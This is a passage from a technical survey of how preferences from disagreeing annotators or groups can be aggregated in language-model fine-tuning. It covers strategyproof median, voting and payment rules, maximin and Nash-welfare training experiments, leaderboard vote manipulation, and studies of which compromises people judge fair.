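To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a rule that is only approximately strategyproof. They estimate each labeller's feature weights separately, take the median for each feature, and train the policy on the medians.

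Medians are hard to manipulate. Suppose five labellers' weights for length are −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4. The median is 1, so the model should write longer answers. The labeller at −2 wants shorter ones, but reporting −100 leaves the median at 1. Averaging the weights instead would let the same lie lower the result from 1 to about −19.

The proof also assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each median, which a labeller cannot change in their own favour. The assumption fails whenever more of one feature means less of another, as with $a$ and $b$ above. Suppose three labellers' weights for detail and humour are (1, 0.4), (3, 1) and (0.9, 2). Both medians are 1, so $a$ wins, but the first labeller slightly prefers $b$. If they report a weight of 3 for detail, that median rises to 3 and $b$ wins by 2.25 to 2. Many features of chatbot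 answers are linked like this. For example, a longer answer can contain more detail, and a more cautious one may be less useful.

Even with independent features, the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. An estimate may have the wrong sign by accident, and this gives labellers some reason to adjust their answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the possible gain from lying is at most about

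$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller, and $\kappa$ is smaller when those comparisons are informative about every policy the model could end up with. Ordinary guarantees for reward learning only require good data about the best policy. Here, a lie might lead to any policy, so the data must cover them all.

They also bound the loss in average utility at roughly

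$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

The second term comes from estimation errors. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant. The first term is the difference between the median and the average. It vanishes as the number of labellers grows only if the two coincide in the population, as they do when preferences are spread symmetrically. In the 60/40 case, the median gap between A and B is 2 units in favour of A, while the average is 0.8 units in favour of B, and adding labellers from the same population would not bring these figures closer. The median method protects against liars partly by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it also ignores strong preferences that minorities report honestly.

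### Voting on each question and drawing lots

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe exactly which rules are strategyproof in their setting. Such a rule in effect offers each person a menu of models that depends only on what the others report, and gives them their favourite from it. The weighted sum doesn't always give people their favourite. With the majority's report fixed, the minority can get A, B or C depending on how much it exaggerates, so all three are on its menu, but if it answers honestly it gets A, which it likes least.

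One rule that passes is to hold a separate vote on each question the model will face, in which annotators say only which of two responses they prefer. Extra votes for a response never make the model less likely to choose it, so voting for the response you like less never helps. You also can't exaggerate, because the vote doesn't record how strongly you feel. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because each vote has only two options and a person's total utility is the sum of what they get on each question. With three or more responses to a question, developers would need some way to combine the pairwise votes, and annotators could again manipulate the result.

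Random dictatorship, which selects the favourite of a randomly drawn person, is a special case. It remains strategyproof if some people are more likely to be drawn than others, as long as the developer fixes those chances before seeing any reports. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a single model can match or come arbitrarily close to the utilities that the lottery would give everyone, so developers do not need to store a separate model for each person.

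Both rules share the drawback of ignoring how strongly people feel. In the 60/40 case, a majority vote always picks A, and random dictatorship picks it 60% of the time, although B has the higher average utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure utility relative to a random choice between the responses, so it can be negative. With utility measured this way, random dictatorship may achieve almost none of the possible gain in the worst case, when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. None of their four datasets had a pattern this extreme, and the losses there were limited.

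Kim, Zhang and colleagues aim to limit manipulation rather than achieve full strategyproofness. Their rule makes each response's probability proportional to its lowest win rate. Under this rule, a group with population share $w$ cannot raise its favourite's probability above $(w+1)/2$ by lying, so the limit for a group of 20% is 60%. Borda count and Nash learning from human feedback have no comparable limit, because in a close contest a small group can raise a response's probability from 0 to 1 by lying.

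The limit is often much tighter. In the three-response example, honest answers give C, the minority's favourite, a probability of 17%. The minority can raise this to at most 20%, by ranking A above B. But that lie also reduces B's probability to zero and raises A's from 67% to 80%, so the minority's value falls from 0.23 to 0.20. The limit covers only the probability of a group's favourite response, so a lie that reaches it can still leave the group worse off, as it does here.

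Kim, Zhang and colleagues also simulated manipulation on the film rankings they used to test proportionality. A lying group raised the probability of its favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under ordinary reward training, 1.2 points under Nash learning and 0.09 points under a version of the researchers' own rule that slightly favoured films with high win rates.

### Charging people for their influence

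Payments can make honest reporting the best choice while keeping the weighted sum. The usual method, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each participant for the loss that their report causes the others. If the minority in the three-response example doubles the numbers it reports, the model switches from A to B, and the majority loses 0.1 per person, or 0.08 after weighting. The minority must pay that 0.08 but gains only 0.06 after weighting, so lying leaves it worse off.

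Honest participants may have to pay too. Without the majority, the model would answer C, which is worth 0.12 to the minority after weighting, instead of A, which is worth only 0.02 to them. The majority therefore owes the difference of 0.10, even though it told the truth.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply this idea to labellers who give each answer a probability instead of picking one. In their example, one labeller thinks the first of two answers should get a probability of 0.6, and everybody else thinks it should get 0.2. The rule takes the lowest probability anyone gave to each answer and rescales these to sum to 1, so if everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets 1/3. If the lone labeller reports 13/15 instead of 0.6, the first answer gets the 0.6 that labeller wanted, however many others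 there are.

Park and colleagues' charges remove this incentive for a family of such rules, assuming that a labeller's dissatisfaction equals a particular mathematical distance between their own probabilities and the final ones. Each rule in the family needs a different distance. If labellers care about the outcome in some other way, the charges may not make them honest. Developers would also have to collect money from people they normally pay. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could do this through taxes, or a company could adjust each labeller's pay.

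Charges seem more practical when the participants are organisations. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers hospitals or company departments that share the cost of training one model. Each reports a reward model and how many members it has, and the developer maximises the weighted sum of the rewards minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

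They prove that, without payments, a group that sees some value in every response but prefers some to others can gain by lying, whatever the other groups report. It only has to claim that its least favourite response is even worse. Even small lies work, because the penalty makes the trained model give every response some probability, and those probabilities shift gradually as the reports change. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the three-response example, if the minority reports A as worth 0 instead of 0.1, the model answers A 49% of the time instead of 54%, and B 49% instead of 44%.

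Sun and colleagues adapt the VCG charge to include the penalty, and prove that each group then does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly. If the reward models the developer uses differ from the reported ones by at most $\varepsilon$, a group of $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its preferences. The main drawback is the extra computation. To find out how much the others lose because of a group, the developer has to train another model without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early or using versions of the model saved during the main run. Stopping early keeps honesty optimal but may produce negative charges. Using saved versions avoids negative charges but no longer strictly guarantees honesty.

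They tested the charges on Llama-2 7B, an open language model, with two artificial groups in each experiment. In one experiment, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without the charges, a group got a better model for itself by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. With them, honest reporting was the best strategy in every case tested. The groups were reward models following fixed strategies, so the experiments confirm that the calculation works but don't show how people would respond to the charges.

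These charges work because the objective is a sum, so the developer can separate one group's utility from everybody else's. Sun and colleagues note that the method does not extend to Nash welfare or MaxMin-RLHF. This favours the weighted sum, but the charges also let people buy influence. A rich hospital could outbid a poor one even if its patients needed the changes less.

Other payments reward honest answers directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends looking at peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's and so does not require a known correct answer. This could discourage careless work, but an annotator who cares enough about the final model may accept lower pay to influence it.

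Developers don't need payments to keep annotators honest when they can eventually check the answers. Hao and Duan (2026) study drivers who judge a model's statements about traffic, which road sensors later confirm or refute, in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*. Their method gives more weight to drivers who have been accurate, and they prove that honesty is then each driver's best strategy. A median does worse here because it never gives full weight to the most accurate driver. This defence does not help with disagreements about values, because no sensor can check a political opinion or a preference for short answers.

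### Do annotators actually lie?

There is little direct evidence that annotators misreport their preferences to steer language models. Hao and Duan cite two examples from other fields. Weather forecasters sometimes exaggerate the chance of rain. Hao and Duan attribute this to a desire for influence, but forecasters may instead want to avoid blame for a wet day. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, give false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work, a motive that gives them no reason to care what a model learns.

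Ordinary unreliability is much better documented than deliberate manipulation. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback and found that annotators' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. They attribute the inconsistent answers to people who have no real opinion, form one on the spot or understand the question differently. Such inconsistency would make lies hard to detect, though it doesn't show that anyone was lying.

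Public leaderboards offer a clearer motive, since a high position is good publicity for a company. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports identifying, with very high accuracy, which model had written an answer, which would let a dishonest voter favour a chosen model. The researchers also worked with the site's operators to simulate how many votes it would take to change the rankings. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site's safeguards include detecting malicious users, blocking bots and limiting votes from each internet address. This work shows that manipulation is feasible and can be cheap, but does not measure how often it happens.

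Paid annotators usually have weak reasons to manipulate a model. They often don't know how the developer will combine their answers, each of them supplies a small part of the data, and they could lose their jobs if they are caught. Ordinary users have more at stake, because they will use the model themselves, and they are harder to check. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers aren't feasible with anonymous users. Developers who collect feedback from the public therefore have more reason to worry about organised campaigns, especially if they use maximin or let groups register themselves.

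## What happened when models were trained or selected under different welfare functions?

In the three-response example, the weighted sum, Nash welfare and maximin each pick a different response. Experiments with language models have usually found much smaller differences between the rules. In one of the earliest experiments, people rated the results, and switching between the three rules had no detectable benefit.

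### Choosing a consensus statement

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a model at DeepMind to write statements that people with different political views could accept. The participants, all in the UK, worked in groups of four or five on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit.

1. Each participant wrote a short opinion.
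2. A version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicted how strongly each participant would agree with each candidate.
4. A welfare function combined the predictions and selected one candidate.
5. The participants rated it on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

The reward model takes a person's written opinion as input, so it can make predictions for someone who has never compared any statements. A paragraph of text replaces the thousands of comparisons that a separate reward for each person might require. The model was trained on 10,434 pairs of statements that earlier participants had rated at least two points apart.

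Selection helped when it used a utilitarian rule, which picked the candidate with the highest average predicted agreement. On questions that had divided the group, everybody at least somewhat agreed with one of the selected statements 40.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the same model without selection. Selection also raised the rating given by the least satisfied member of the group, although the rule was based only on the average.

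Bakker and colleagues then ran a separate experiment with three versions of the selection step, which used the average, the product or the minimum of the predictions. No version produced the statements that scored highest on its own measure, although each was intended to. Only one difference was larger than chance would easily explain, and it was the opposite of what was intended. Statements selected for the highest average agreement had a higher minimum than those selected for the highest minimum.

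Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian rule already did so much for dissenters that the other rules had little to add. The set-up makes this plausible. Each person in a group of five has a fifth of the weight, so a utilitarian rule can't ignore anyone as easily as it could ignore 1% of a population. The model also received everyone's opinion before writing any of the candidates. And on about half of the questions in the main evaluation, the group's members were all on the same side from the start.

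Errors in the predictions may explain why choosing by the minimum did worse even for the least satisfied member. Suppose all five members would rate one statement 5.5 and another 5, and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Choosing by the average of the five predictions finds the better statement about 79% of the time, because the errors partly cancel. Choosing by the minimum finds it only about 70% of the time, because the lowest prediction is often just the one with the largest error. Averaging can therefore help the least satisfied person more when people mostly agree about which statements are good.

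The choice of welfare function should matter more when the candidates treat people very differently. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) considers a health programme with too few resources for everybody. A health worker might ask it to give priority to both older people and people with low incomes. A language model writes many possible reward functions for this request, a simulation estimates how much each would help the two groups, and a welfare function chosen by the user selects one. Some candidates greatly favoured one group over the other. An earlier system let the language model choose, and it sometimes picked a candidate that was not Pareto optimal. Neither Nash welfare nor a weighted sum with positive weights would do that.

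### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained the model itself on a maximin objective, whereas reranking leaves the model unchanged. They first grouped the annotators by expectation–maximisation, assigning each one to the single reward model that best predicted their choices. At each step of policy training, they then identified the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusted the policy to raise that group's reward.

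The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In 80% of the training comparisons the more positive review won, and in the other 20% the shorter one did. Ordinary pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because a review can be both positive and short.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated all the annotators, following written descriptions of what each group liked. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 of them for training. After four rounds, the clustering had put every user in the right group.

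Chakraborty and colleagues also used one of these pairs to test how well a pooled reward model predicts each group's choices as the minority shrinks.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, the reward model was less accurate for the minority than a coin toss, which would get 50%. Most of the fall in minority accuracy had already happened at 2:1. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss it. If we weight the two groups by size, accuracy is 68.6% at 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1.

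The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging on behalf of each group, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. The first figure in each cell is for the group that was the majority at 10:1, and the second is for the minority.

| Pair of groups | Pooled training, 10:1 | Pooled training, 1:1 | Maximin training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 57.5%, 60.0% |
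| 2 | 54.0%, 46.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% |
| 3 | 56.0%, 45.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

Compared with pooled training at 10:1, maximin raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. But maximin's two reward models seem to have been trained on data from equal numbers of users, so pooled training at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, the second group's win rate rose by 8 points in one pair and 2 to 3 points in the others. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

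The experiment also changed the number of rewards along with the welfare function. The maximin model had a separate reward for each group, while the pooled model had one reward for everybody. A weighted sum of the separate rewards might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't test one. Since both groups did at least as well under maximin, the pooled model had probably missed improvements that would have suited everyone. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much average utility maximin gives up when one group can gain only at the other's expense.

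Chakraborty and colleagues support their method with what they call an impossibility result, a lower bound on how much a group loses under a pooled model compared with a model trained for that group alone. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. This is a good argument against pooling but a weaker one for maximin. If groups want different things, any single model must be worse for some of them than a model of their own, so maximin can only change how much each group loses.

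### Making the rules cheaper to train

A developer who trains a policy directly on a welfare function has to retrain it whenever the rule changes. The projection method of Xiong and Singh avoids this by solving a series of weighted-sum problems, which require only policies that developers have already trained.

The method starts from a target, such as a value of at least 0.55 for both groups in the three-response example. It begins with equal weights, which select B, worth 0.9 to the majority and 0.4 to the minority. Only the minority is below the target, so the next step gives it all the weight and selects C. The average of B and C is worth 0.7 to the majority and 0.5 to the minority, which is still too low for the minority, so the method selects C twice more. The resulting policy answers B a quarter of the time and C otherwise, and meets the target with values of 0.6 and 0.55. For other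 welfare functions, the target is the set of all combinations of values with high enough welfare, and the weights point from the current values towards the nearest point in that set.

Xiong and Singh used Llama-2 7B to test a practical version that averages model weights instead of policies. They treated three qualities, harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, as the groups and scored them with publicly available reward models. They used a power mean with an exponent of ½, halfway between the weighted sum and Nash welfare, and measured how far each policy fell short of the target.

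With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the projection method missed by 0.015, while an ordinary weighted sum missed by 0.103. For harmlessness and humour, the two methods were almost tied, at 0.720 and 0.723. Across all the weights tested, the weighted sum was sometimes much worse than the projection method and sometimes just as good, so how much the exponent matters depends on which goals conflict.

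Training directly on the power mean did far worse, missing by 1.314 and 1.970 in the same two cases. The formula requires positive numbers, so Xiong and Singh replaced negative rewards with zero. They suspect that this removed the training signal, because an improvement from very bad to slightly bad no longer changed the reward. If they are right, the choice of zero can stop training from working, in addition to the theoretical problem it seemed to pose for Nash welfare.

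Xiong and Singh also compared their projection method with direct maximin training. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two scores was 0.034 with the projection method and −0.135 with direct training. On harmlessness and humour, direct training did slightly better, with a lower score of 1.146 against 1.097. They describe their method as better and more stable, but by the maximin standard each method did better on one of the two pairs.

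Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, found a shortcut for maximin in particular. Let $J_g(\pi)$ be group $g$'s expected reward under policy $\pi$ minus the KL penalty. Then

$$\max_\pi \min_g J_g(\pi) = \min_\lambda \max_\pi \sum_g \lambda_g J_g(\pi)$$

where the weights $\lambda_g$ are not negative and add up to 1. On the right-hand side, imagine an opponent who picks the weights to make the best achievable weighted sum as low as possible. In the three-response example without a penalty, the opponent picks maximin's effective weights, and the best achievable sum equals the maximin value of 0.567.

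For any fixed weights, developers can combine the groups' own policies with the same multiplication formula as for an ordinary weighted sum. Maximin therefore needs no further reinforcement learning, only a search for one weight per group. The search samples responses from the reference model and raises the weight of any group whose own policy would be unlikely to give the combined policy's answers. This saves computation in training, but every group's model still has to run when the combined policy generates an answer.

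Before combining the rewards, Wang and colleagues put them on a common scale by subtracting

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_g(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

from group $g$'s reward for each prompt. They call this normalisation, but it changes the rule. The amount subtracted is the highest value, after the penalty, that any policy could give the group on that prompt. Maximin on the adjusted rewards therefore minimises the largest loss that any group suffers compared with having its own model.

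In the three-response example with a very small penalty, the adjusted rule produces a model that answers B 83% of the time and C 17%, which leaves each group 0.167 below what its own model would give it. Ordinary maximin reverses these proportions. Two developers could both say they used maximin and end up with these two models.

Wang and colleagues report that their method matched or beat MaxMin-RLHF with much less computation, including on an assistant based on Qwen 2.5-7B, another open model, that had to balance three objectives. Like the tests of the projection method, these experiments balanced qualities of answers rather than the preferences of different people. They show that maximin is computationally practical, but don't test how it would affect people who disagree.

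### Predicting survey answers in many countries

Surveys record real disagreement among many people. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes and treated each country as a group. In federated training, each group keeps its data on its own computers and sends only rewards to a central server. A small model for each country predicted how its respondents would answer and rewarded the central language model, Gemma-2B-it, for giving similar answers.

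The server combined the countries' rewards by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far. Nash welfare was not among the rules. In one task, the language model ranked the possible answers to each question from most to least popular. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how many positions in the ranking the model got right, with the top positions counting most.

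| How the server combined rewards | Average score | Worst-served country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Training on the minimum lowered the average score by 0.05, and even the worst-served country did slightly worse than when the server took the average. Bakker and colleagues found the same. One possible reason is that the server took the minimum separately for each question, so a different country could set the reward each time. A country that did badly overall would then influence training only on the questions where it scored lowest.

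Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule and credit it with the best results for the worst-served country. Their table doesn't support this for the ranking task above. They cite 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-served country, but that is the rule's average score. The worst-served country got 0.45, which is lower than under plain averaging.

In the other main task, the model predicted what share of people would choose each answer, and the rules gave even more similar results. When each country's reward depended on how closely the predictions pointed in the same direction as its own answers, all four rules had an average error of 0.05 and a worst-country error of 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. The adaptive rule switches to plain averaging whenever the countries' rewards are similar enough, which was probably true for much of this task.

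These differences are small, and the table gives no error margins, so some of them may be due to chance. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew data may make agreement between groups relatively easy. Predicting the answer people typically give is also different from predicting the answer they want from a chatbot. For example, a person in one country might accept an answer that describes the range of opinion across the world, but this experiment would score it as a poor match.

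### Deciding whose labels to collect

A welfare function can also influence training earlier, by determining whose preferences developers pay to measure. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cheap AI model that guesses how each person would choose between pairs of responses. The developer can replace a fifth of these guesses with people's real choices and has to decide which guesses to replace.

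Here the "utility" in the welfare function is the accuracy of a person's labels, not how much that person likes the model's answers. Larger AI models estimate where the cheap model is likely to predict people's preferences wrongly. The method then repeatedly picks the comparison for which a real label would raise welfare the most. With an exponent of 1, it aims for the highest average accuracy, while a lower exponent favours people whose preferences the cheap model predicts badly. Developers can also give extra weight to a group that matters especially for the application.

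The people were personas, written descriptions of individuals, and the "real" choices in the training experiments were synthetic labels from an existing dataset. Ding and colleagues scored label accuracy from 0 to 100. For African personas, the average was 81.9 with no real choices, 85.5 when real choices replaced a random fifth of the guesses, and 90.4 with their method at an exponent of 1. For the worst-served tenth of personas, the scores were 77.1, 81.8 and 87.5, so aiming for the highest average already helped them a great deal.

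Lowering the exponent from 1 to −5 added only 0.08 to 0.29 points for the worst-served tenth across the four main datasets. The personas' scores were close together, so even an exponent of −5, which might seem close to maximin, gave them similar weights. On the African data, a persona at 77.1 initially got only about 25% more weight than one at 81.9. The difference would have been about 44% if the researchers had not added 0.5 to everyone's utility, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

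Changing the weights had a much larger effect. With the exponent at 1, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas raised the accuracy of their labels by 9 to 10 points. More than a third of the budget then went to this tenth, leaving less for everyone else. Lowering the exponent to −5 while keeping the double weight restored some of the others' losses, adding 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-served tenth.

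Most of these differences disappeared once the researchers trained a model on the labels. On two of the datasets, they tested how well models trained under four welfare settings predicted the personas' choices on new comparisons. Across the settings, the results for the average persona, the worst-served tenth and the priority group each varied by at most 0.13 points. Choosing labels by this method rather than at random or by the cheap model's uncertainty improved the same results by at least 0.37 points, so better information about the personas' preferences mattered about three times as much as the choice of welfare function.

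Ding and colleagues also asked 13 people to rank responses from the trained models by how well they suited a given persona. On average, responses from the model trained with their method ranked about as high as those from a model trained entirely on real labels, and higher than those from models that used the simpler ways of choosing. But the models were given the persona's description and could adapt their answers to it, so this experiment didn't require a compromise between personas.

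### Do errors in the reward model matter more than the rule?

The small differences in these experiments may mean that people agree more than the theory assumes. But errors in the estimated rewards could also hide the effect of the rule.

Zhong and colleagues prove that their method needs data at the same rate under all three rules. The method is cautious, in that it judges each policy by the least favourable rewards consistent with the comparisons. Apart from a constant factor, the welfare of the resulting policy falls short of the best by at most

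$$K\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(k^2 + \frac{d\,k^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons from each party, $M$ is the number of parties, $d$ is the number of features, and $k$ is the number of shared components from which every party's reward is built. $K$ is smaller when the comparisons are informative about the best policy. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, whichever rule the developer uses. More parties also help, because they share the cost of learning the common components.

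Methods with the same rate can still differ in accuracy. If parties supply different amounts of data, $n$ counts only the data from the party that supplies the least. If everyone in the three-response example makes the same number of comparisons, the minority supplies a quarter as many as the majority, so the estimate of its value is about twice as uncertain. A weighted sum multiplies this error by 0.2, while maximin takes on the full error whenever the minority is the worst off.

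The effect of an error also depends on how close the responses are. The figures below assume that the model always gives the same response. They show how large an error in one group's estimated value for one response must be to change each rule's choice.

| Rule | Correct choice | Smallest error that changes it | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A | 0.025 | B |
| Weighted Nash welfare | B | 0.16 | A |
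| Maximin | C | 0.10 | B |

The weighted sum's choice is the easiest for an error to change. The mistaken choice barely changes the weighted sum, but it quadruples the minority's value. Errors of this size are likely in practice. The pooled reward model that Chakraborty and colleagues trained predicted only about 70% of choices correctly, even when the groups were equally large. With such errors, noise may decide between A and B more often than the developer's choice between the weighted sum and Nash welfare does.

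Zhong and colleagues also ran a small simulation, without a language model, in which 24 parties formed three equal clusters with different preferences. Their policy, which was optimized for Nash welfare, came closer than pooled training not only to the best possible Nash welfare but also to the highest average and the highest minimum. This supports the idea that keeping the parties' preferences separate can bring most of the benefit, whichever rule then combines them.

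The KL penalty is another reason trained models may differ less than the rules do. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, and training rewards each response by its welfare under the chosen rule. The minority's expected value is then as follows.

| Rule | No penalty | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Weighted Nash welfare | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
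| Maximin | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Without a penalty, the choice of rule can make the minority six times as well off. With $\beta = 1$, it can make them at most about 16% better off, because all three policies stay close to the reference model, which is worth 0.37 to the minority. The penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the differences in reward, so rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing $\beta$. An experiment with a strong penalty could therefore find almost no difference between rules that would produce very different models under a weaker one.

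## Which rule do people judge fair, and which do deployed systems use?

In the most direct experiment so far, people asked to choose a compromise strongly preferred the one with the highest Nash welfare to the one with the highest sum. Companies rarely say which rule their chatbots follow. The few systems with a published rule use a product, a voting method, or an average that balances opposing camps.

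### Which compromise do people choose?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three equally large groups by shortening waits or journeys, making visits cheaper or adding years of life. Participants saw how much each group would gain and picked the "best compromise".

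To find cases where the rules disagree, the researchers generated 19,657 scenarios in which every gain was 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the product favoured different proposals in only 162 of them. One scenario included these two options for reducing the cost of a medical visit.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
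| Equal | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

With these three values, the two rules disagree only when one proposal gives every group 51 and the other gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. Nash welfare and maximin both pick the equal proposal, so these scenarios test whether people reject a very unequal outcome but don't distinguish Nash welfare from maximin.

The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed a test on reading the charts used in the survey. One chart showed each proposal as bars whose total area matched the sum, and another showed it as a box whose volume matched the product. The survey had four versions, which included the first chart, the second, both or neither, and about 100 people saw each version. A participant who guessed would pick any given proposal a third of the time.

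| Choice | With one or both charts | Without charts |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's proposal, when the rules disagreed | 67–76% | 54% |
| The sum's proposal, when the rules disagreed | 11–18% | 17% |
| The proposal both rules favoured, when they agreed | 64–76% | 42% |

People still preferred Nash's proposal when they saw only the chart designed to display the sum. The answers without charts are less reliable, because 29% of those to the disagreement scenarios went to the proposal that neither rule recommended, so many people may have struggled with the numbers. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) also reports that question format strongly affects how well people can express their preferences in participatory budgeting, where residents help decide how to spend public money.

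Moore and colleagues found the same trend in scenarios with gains from 1 to 101, where the rules disagreed 17% of the time. Participants also strongly preferred Nash's proposal in scenarios where it differed from maximin's. Nash's proposal was also more popular whenever it differed from that of a sum with a penalty for inequality. But at some moderate penalties the two proposals were always the same, so the experiment can't rule out that people think in terms of such a penalty.

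These results don't establish that people favour Nash bargaining. The word "compromise" suggests meeting in the middle, and people might have answered differently if asked which proposal was best. The gains were also measured in dollars, minutes, days or years rather than utility. Someone who thinks the first $50 off a medical bill helps more than the next $50 would choose the equal proposal just by adding up benefits. Choosing the proposal with the largest product of gains could therefore reflect either this view or a concern for fairness, because maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains.

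The zero point also affects which proposal has the higher product. If every figure in the table were 30 higher, the unequal proposal would have the higher product, by 531,991 to 531,441. Few participants seem likely to change their minds because of that shift. The groups were always the same size, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether a group of 1% should count for less than a group of 60%.

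A later British study, which avoids the word "compromise", asked a representative sample of 300 people to judge uncertain levels of life satisfaction for themselves and for others (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025, *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*). Most disliked personal risk, but they disliked inequality in society even more, whatever their politics. In Harsanyi's argument, an impartial observer dislikes inequality only because they might turn out to be one of the unlucky, so the two aversions should be equally strong. The extra aversion to inequality favours a rule with an exponent below 1, though the study did not ask people to choose between rules.

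Majority opinion can't disprove any of Harsanyi's premises. It is more relevant to whether users would accept a rule, which a developer who wants public consent has reason to care about. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing datasets, the rules disagreed in 15% of cases in a collection of everyday moral dilemmas but in only 0.7% of comparisons based on national attitudes to trolley problems. These figures are rough because they depend on how the researchers turned the data into utilities.

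The researchers also gave the scenarios to language models. When the two rules favoured different proposals, GPT-4 picked the Nash rule's choice in 83% to 93% of cases, depending on the version, and never picked the sum's choice. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, it chose that proposal only 40% to 65% of the time. It could usually find the largest sum or product when asked to, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. It may simply have been picking equal numbers. Claude 3 gave similar answers. Both models are old, and newer ones may answer differently, but these results are a reason not to assume that a model asked for a fair compromise will apply any consistent rule.

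### What are annotators for?

A rule for combining preferences matters only if the developer treats annotators' preferences as something to combine. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, which means the developer should follow their decision because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees.

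OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the first role openly: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". OpenAI preferred annotators who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time, and the researchers used a shared chat room to answer annotators' questions about difficult cases. In this role, an annotator's disagreement with the developer counts as a mistake, and the developer can overrule it.

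Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants was closer to the second role. Anthropic let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not screen them for agreement. It chose them mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of crowds. In a paper from the same year, DeepMind asked annotators whether an answer broke specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. Coyne also classes these judgments as evidence.

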